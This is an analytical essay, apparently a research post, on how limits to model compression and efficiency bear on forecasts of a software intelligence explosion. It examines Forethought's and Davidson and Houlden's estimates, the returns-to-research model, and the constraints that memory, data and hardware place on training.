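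Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the remaining threefold yearly gain. A model with 40 billion parameters that learns from this year's best model may match one with 100 billion that learned from last year's. A commenter replied that distillation is a single invention, so it can help small models catch up with large ones only once, and after that they only keep pace. Both can be right, because students of a fixed size can keep improving if their teachers do. But that improvement comes from the teacher, which may have cost far more to train than its predecessor. The capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues measured also limits how much a given student can gain from a better teacher.

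### Room used and room left

Suppose developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights one year and from 8-bit to 4-bit the next. Memory per weight halves each year, but only two more halvings remain before each weight has a single bit. Extending the trend over a decade would wrongly predict a thousandfold saving, because the yearly rate, though accurate, doesn't show how much further memory can fall. Measured falls of 3, 6 or 60 times a year have the same problem, and nobody knows where those trends have to stop.

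Past rates are even harder to extrapolate because some gains depend on scale. If training budgets stop growing, gains like the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM stop too. But Forethought notes that larger budgets may reveal methods that look useless in small experiments, so future improvements could be larger than past ones. It sees the importance of scale as a reason to trust past rates less, whether they turn out to be too high or too low.

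Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. How soon a run at the cap could match what now takes 10^26 FLOP depends on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, it would take about four years. At Scher's median rate of 16 times a year, it would take less than two. If the compute needed halves every 13 months, it would take about seven years, and perhaps much longer, since most of the gain behind that figure came from a single change of network. All three calculations assume a further hundredfold gain is possible at that scale, which past rates cannot establish.

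## How compression limits change forecasts of large efficiency gains

Forecasters can't tell from past rates of improvement how much more efficient AI can become, so some try to estimate that directly. They compare the computation used to train an AI system with the computation a human brain performs while it learns, then judge how far software could improve on the brain.

### Thirteen orders of magnitude, and six to sixteen

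If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second and a person learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues assume that a future GPT-6 will take 10^29 FLOP to train and that each of its operations is about as useful as one in a brain. Matching the brain's efficiency would then improve training efficiency by 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). They add 4 to 12 OOMs for improvements on human learning, for a total of 9 to 17. Their estimate is the midpoint, 13.

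Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the possible gains in software efficiency at 13 orders of magnitude in its summary but 12 in its main text, where it estimates that 7 orders of magnitude are possible beyond the brain's efficiency. It equates these gains with about four jumps in ability, each as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Both estimates cover only software, and better chips and more chips would add to them.

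The later estimate, in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, starts when AI systems can do all the work of AI research. Forethought defines this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. If training such a system takes 10^28 FLOP, it is 4 OOMs less efficient than a brain. The paper widens this to 2 to 6 OOMs because the figures for both the AI system and the brain are uncertain. It also lists seven ways AI might become more efficient than the brain.

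| Improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a network of the brain's size | 10–100,000× |
| A larger share of the data relevant to the job | 3–10× |
| Better-quality data | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able | 3–10× |
| Fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm | 3–30× |
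| Better coordination between copies | 3–10× |

The low ends of the rows multiply to about 4 OOMs and the high ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the high figure to 10 OOMs because 14 seems extremely high to them and some gains may be counted in more than one row. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs below the brain gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs of upward gains. They warn repeatedly that this range rests on guesswork.

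From this range and their other assumptions, they estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

### The brain as an undertrained network

The first row of the table contributes up to 5 of the 14 OOMs. It is based on the estimate that a brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, which roughly correspond to parameters, but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data, one per second for 30 years. That is one piece of data per 100,000 synapses, far below the 20 or so tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla scaling law recommends. According to Forethought, the law implies that a better-proportioned network could match the brain with 4.5 OOMs less computation.

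That would be about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, enough to train a network with 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. Such a network could hold about a billion bits of facts at the capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Accepting the full 4.5 OOMs means believing that a network this size could match a human adult if it learned the way a brain does.

The Chinchilla rule also describes transformers, and a different learning method could have a different best ratio. A brain can't get more data by spending more energy, so it is like a developer with little text and plenty of computation. Kim and colleagues found in their experiments that the best choice in that situation was a very large network for the amount of data. The brain's size may therefore help it learn from so little data. If so, the estimate includes the brain's efficient learning and then adds a further gain for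 making the network smaller relative to its data, which would remove part of what makes that learning efficient. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain's best ratio might be completely different. Without this row, the range beyond the brain would be about 3 to 9 OOMs, before any reduction for double counting.

The calculation behind the row is also about a downward gain, because it finds the computation needed to match a brain's performance. Davidson and Houlden then add that gain to a total for upward gains. Downward and upward gains are equal only if better methods shift the line relating computation to ability without changing its slope.

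### How the limit slows the feedback loop

The distance to the limit affects how long research can keep accelerating. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an earlier Forethought paper, explains this with a toy model in which AI researchers run on a fixed set of chips and each writes one paper a month. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

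Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, the second six and the third 18, and the number of researchers doubles each time. One researcher finishes the first doubling in two months, two researchers finish the second in three months, and four finish the third in 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in 1.5 months, and progress speeds up. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

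Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that r will be 1.2 when AI systems take over the research. They assume that it then falls in a straight line with each further OOM and reaches zero at the limit:

r = 1.2 × (1 − x/d),

where x is the number of OOMs gained since the start and d is the distance to the limit. Setting r to 1 gives x = d/6. For d = 11, the middle of their range, progress stops accelerating after 1.8 OOMs. For d = 3, it stops after 0.5. The value of 3 is illustrative and does not follow from any compression limit, although *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* does describe a scenario in which a rapid burst of software progress slows after about 3 OOMs.

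With the other median values, the acceleration is small in both cases. Each doubling of software takes

2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. At an r of 1.2, that makes a doubling only about 3% shorter than the last. Running the formula forward, progress at its fastest is at most a third faster than at the start for d = 11, and about a tenth faster for d = 3. In both cases it is back to its starting speed after 31% of the distance.

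Most of the speed comes from automation, which in the median case makes software progress eight times as fast as it is now. Software efficiency that now doubles every three months would then double in about 11 days. Even with d = 3, the first 2 orders of magnitude take well under a year in the model. A low limit therefore shortens the burst of progress but doesn't prevent it. The distance to the limit matters much more if r starts at 2 or 3, because progress then accelerates for most of the way.

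A nearer limit should also reduce the starting value of r. Davidson and Houlden first estimated 1.7, then lowered it to 1.2, assuming that the limit is 10 OOMs from today's software and that developers will cover 3 of those before automation. If the limit is only 3 OOMs beyond automation, developers will have covered half of the total 6 OOMs by the time automation arrives, and the same reasoning gives a starting r of 0.85. At that value, progress would never accelerate beyond the initial jump.

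The straight line is a guess. According to the paper, returns might fall much sooner if further gains need enormous experiments, or they might stay high until software is within an order of magnitude of the limit.

### The limits side by side

The table lists what each compression limit applies to and how much room it leaves.

| Limit | Resource | Grade | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts in the weights | Memory | Proved bound, combined with a measured capacity of 2 bits per parameter | At most 4× below 8-bit weights |
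| Bits per weight | Memory | Measured | 4× from 4 bits to 1, but only about 1.5× for the same ability |
| Parameters needed for facts | Parameters | Measured ceiling of 2 to 4 bits each | Little progress so far |
| Parameters needed for reasoning | Parameters | No limit known | Unknown |
| Entropy of text | Loss | Proved floor with an estimated value | Unknown, and not a cap on ability |
| Text needed to learn facts | Training tokens | Proved bound with an estimated value | About 1,000×, against 4× to 13× in small experiments |
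| Memory for a long context | Memory per token | Proved for the worst case | At most about 60× below a 16-bit cache, against about 7× in tests |
| Share of the network in use | FLOP per token | Estimated from a fitted curve | At most 14× over a dense network at 10^22 FLOP, partly used already |
| Length of written reasoning | Tokens per answer | Proved growth for some problems, with measured savings | 2.6× to 11× on mathematics questions |

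Multiplying the entries in the last column would not give the total room for improvement. The first two rows both concern the memory for the weights, so multiplying them would count some of the same bits twice. Other rows describe methods that trade one resource for another. Sparse networks do less arithmetic per token but take up more memory, and the methods that learn from less text use much more computation. A smaller cache saves memory when a model answers a long question but does almost nothing to reduce the resources needed for training.

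Forethought's estimates concern training computation, and only a few of the rows in the table affect it directly. The estimate that training text could shrink a thousandfold assumes a learner with unlimited computation, and the possible gain from sparsity is small compared with the forecasts. The largest part of the forecast gains comes from better learning from better data, and no theorem or measurement sets a limit on it.

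### What storage limits rule out

The limits matter more if we read the forecasts as a fall in the computation needed for a fixed ability. The next table starts from 10^28 FLOP and reduces it by the forecast gains. For each remaining amount of computation, it gives the size of an ordinary dense network that amount could train at 20 tokens per parameter, and the number of bits of facts the network could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

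| Downward gain | Training computation | Parameters | Capacity for facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 10^22 FLOP | 9 billion | 18 billion bits |
| 11 OOMs | 10^17 FLOP | 29 million | 58 million bits |
| 16 OOMs | 10^12 FLOP | 91,000 | 180,000 bits |

After an efficiency gain of 6 OOMs, a network could still hold the contents of a broad education, but after 16 OOMs it could not hold a competent translator's word list, which contains about 780,000 bits. Changing the ratio of tokens to parameters would help only a little. If the network learned 3 bits from every token at the first reading, the best ratio would let it learn about a million bits. A system that can do all of AI research surely needs more than that, so 16 OOMs, the top of the range, can't be a downward gain for a network that learns everything itself.

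Davidson and Houlden mention that AI systems could write knowledge directly into a program instead of learning it. This might avoid most of the training computation, but the program would still have to store the facts.

These limits mostly don't constrain the estimates if the efficiency gains are taken as better performance from the same compute. A budget of 10^28 FLOP would train a network with about 9 trillion parameters, which has room for 18 trillion bits. If that training were 11 orders of magnitude more efficient, the network would perform like a current design trained with 10^39 FLOP. At the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, that design would need nearly 6 × 10^19 tokens, about four million times the 15 trillion tokens in the largest collections discussed so far. Nobody knows what such a model could do, because neither the text nor the computer needed to train it could exist in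 the near future. The forecasts depend on the assumption that each tenfold increase in effective compute will keep adding as much ability as it has in recent years.

### The historical record

No recorded gain comes close to the forecasts. Davidson and Houlden themselves note that Epoch AI found a gain of 2 OOMs in three years for models at the level of GPT-2, and no clear case of a much larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a gain of more than 20,000 times, or 4.3 OOMs, from LSTMs to modern transformers, extrapolated from small experiments to training runs of 10^23 FLOP. A gain of 11 OOMs would be five million times larger than that.

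This record is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures downward gains, which are reductions in the computation needed to reproduce an old ability. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper pointed out that these should run out sooner than upward gains, which are improvements in what developers can achieve with a fixed amount of computation. Davidson accepted that this weakens the argument. To measure upward gains, someone would have to train the best possible model with the computation used to train GPT-2, then work out how much computation the methods of 2019 would have needed to match it. Davidson knew of no such data.

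The same reader noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Large gains are therefore possible, at least when a technology starts far from its limits. Davidson replied that chips began far behind what evolution had produced and, as he recalled, are still less energy-efficient than the brain. The software forecast requires gains of 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain, and there is no historical record of gains in that range.

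*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses an older disagreement about efficiency gains. One view is that people working on a machine-learning problem soon come close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware, unless someone finds a different approach altogether. The other is that thousands of person-years of further improvements will add up to gains of several orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first view, though not strongly. Despite his doubts about gains in language models, he expects a future kind of AI that needs very little computation to learn.

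### Learning and the size of the genome

The main argument against applying storage limits to these forecasts is that the limits concern what a system has learned, while the forecasts concern how efficiently it learns. A network might need one parameter for every 2 bits of facts and still learn to reason with a thousandth of the computation used today. Retrieval also makes the limits matter less, because a system can look up facts instead of storing them, though it still has to know what to search for.

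The brain is the best evidence that more efficient learning is possible. It learns a profession with about 10^24 FLOP, if the estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second is right, and from far fewer words than a language model reads. This supports the estimated efficiency gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the first automated researchers and the brain, but only if we leave out the computation that went into evolving the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Leaving it out is like counting the computation for distillation without the teacher's. A developer can skip that earlier computation only if somebody already has its result, and nobody has yet worked out the brain's learning algorithm.

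Forethought also argues that the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which limits the brain's learning algorithm to about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. AI systems could write much longer and more complicated algorithms, and perhaps better ones. The genome also shows that a compact set of instructions can produce general intelligence.

A finished brain can hold much more information than the genetic recipe for building it. An adult brain has about 10^14 synapses, and even one bit for each would come to 12.5 terabytes, 100,000 times the recipe's 125 megabytes. The size of the genome therefore offers little support for the idea that a trained system could be small. The code that trains a language model is already much shorter than 125 megabytes, so developers need better code rather than shorter code, and the size of the genome doesn't indicate how much better it could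 be.

### Whether the range is too narrow

Some readers thought the estimate should allow for much larger gains, since the paper doesn't rule them out. Davidson has accepted that his range is too narrow, and widening it should put more weight on very dramatic outcomes.

He then ran the model again with a higher upper bound on how far efficiency could exceed the brain's, 16 orders of magnitude instead of 10. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of more than ten years rose from roughly 15% to about 25%. The forecast for the smaller speedup is therefore not very sensitive to the limit, as one would expect if most of the early speedup comes from automation.

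Compression limits can't answer the objection, because none of them caps how efficient learning can be. But the same reasoning also lowers the bottom of the range. Every row in the list of improvements has a minimum of at least 3x, and measurements support those minimums no better than the maximums. If four of the rows with a minimum of 3x added nothing, the low end would fall by about 2 OOMs. A range that reflects this uncertainty might run from 1 or 2 OOMs beyond the brain to far more than 10, which is too wide to support a precise forecast.

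### Frontier ability on a personal device

Suppose a leading model has a trillion parameters and someone wants the same ability on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of free memory. The model takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and about 140 in the 1-bit format. If it stores as many facts as it can, at 2 bits per parameter, it holds 2 trillion bits of facts. The laptop's memory can hold at most 128 billion bits, or about 6% of that, however the model is compressed. The same ability therefore won't fit on the laptop if it includes recalling everything the large model can.

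The large model's skills might eventually fit on a laptop. A model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and would need 38 times the large model's density to match those skills. If density doubles every 3.5 months, as the Densing Law implies, that would take about a year and a half. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found no clear progress in how densely models store facts. Even at the upper end of its confidence interval, a doubling every 14 months, the same gain would take about six years, and the capacity bound would probably stop the trend before then. The laptop could keep a compressed copy of Wikipedia and many textbooks on its disk, which would cover many gaps in the model's knowledge but not all.

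Context memory is a tighter constraint on a laptop than on a server. With an 80-layer model of the kind described earlier, 100,000 tokens of context take 33 gigabytes at 16 bits. A cache one-seventh that size still takes nearly 5 gigabytes, which doesn't fit in the laptop's memory alongside the 14 gigabytes of weights. The owner would need a model designed to use a smaller cache, a shorter context or more memory.

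Memory bandwidth also limits the laptop's speed. If the laptop can read 200 gigabytes a second from memory, it would produce about 14 tokens a second with a dense network, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 12 minutes. A sparse network would be faster because the laptop would read fewer weights per token. Within a few years, the laptop could plausibly match many of today's frontier skills, though it would run more slowly and recall far fewer facts, and frontier models will have improved by then.

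Training such a model at home is much harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that rules based on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that sustains 10^14 FLOP a second performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. If the dangerous ability now takes 10^26 FLOP, training efficiency has to improve by 4.5 orders of magnitude before that card could train the model in a year. That would take about nine and a half years at the slowest rate *The Closing Window* cites, a threefold improvement each year, and about two and a half years at the fastest, a sixtyfold improvement each year.

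No known limit rules out a downward gain of that size. At the usual ratio of training tokens to parameters, 3 × 10^21 FLOP trains a network with 5 billion parameters, which could hold about 10 billion bits of facts. That might be enough for a narrow dangerous skill, but not for the broad knowledge of a frontier model. Distillation could help, since others have already trained the teacher model. But the required gain is larger than any measured directly, and the forecast dates assume that the trend continues until the gain is reached.

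### Rising ability on a fixed stock of chips

Davidson and Houlden model a case in which the world stops adding chips, and AI systems that can do all of AI research try to improve themselves on the chips they have. This case requires an upward gain.

Compression would help by letting the same chips run more AI researchers. Forethought cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. On fixed chips, each unit of thinking would have to take 4,000 times less chip time. All copies can share one set of weights, but each needs its own cache to hold what it is working on. If caches already fill most of the memory, running 1,000 times as many copies at once means making each cache 1,000 times smaller. Tests have shrunk caches about sevenfold, and for a fixed design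 that must be able to recall anything in its context, the worst-case theorem allows at most about a 60-fold reduction. The copies would need a different design, shorter contexts, or tasks that don't require exact recall.

An appendix to the paper estimates r for running costs alone, leaving out gains in capability. Davidson and Houlden start at about 1 and raise it to between 1 and 2, partly because of distillation, pruning, quantization and better caching. These methods all have diminishing returns. If that increase fades, r returns to about 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down. Compression alone is therefore unlikely to sustain an acceleration for long, and the forecast depends on systems becoming more capable.

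Gains in capability may depend on increasing computing power. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the largest improvements work best at large scale, limits on computing power make new ones harder to discover and less valuable. Davidson and Houlden allow for this dependence by multiplying r by 9/16, because efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance but every 9 months in a broader analysis. Forethought's later figures for language models, 13 and 7 months respectively, give almost the same correction. But they include the switch to the transformer, and without another invention as important, r should be reduced much more.

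Epoch AI finds two errors in the usual models. They probably underestimate how fast software has improved, and correcting this raises the estimate of r. They also count gains from larger training runs as the result of research, and correcting that lowers the estimate. Epoch AI now considers an explosion less likely than it did before, and puts the chance of 5 orders of magnitude of software progress within a year at about 15%.

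*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a smaller forecast that depends heavily on adding chips. It expects training efficiency to rise a further thousandfold over a decade if physical computation grows 10,000-fold and the past ratio between software and hardware growth continues. With a fixed stock of chips, the same rule would predict no gain. That is surely too pessimistic, since better data can raise ability without larger training runs. The paper also gives roughly even odds that a feedback loop in AI research would accelerate progress.

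Data could become the scarcest input. Davidson has said that a lack of careful thought about data is one of the biggest weaknesses of his model. Automated researchers would have to produce most of their own training data. In mathematics and programming, they can check answers by computation, so a fixed stock of chips can keep producing useful data. In biology or engineering, much of what they need to know has to come from experiments, which more computation on existing chips can't replace.

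Chips also need power, cooling and networks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a shortage of these could limit what developers can deploy well before software reaches any fundamental limit. In one of its illustrative cases, physical capacity becomes the constraint before AI reaches human level and delays every later stage, even though the software feedback loop is as strong as before.
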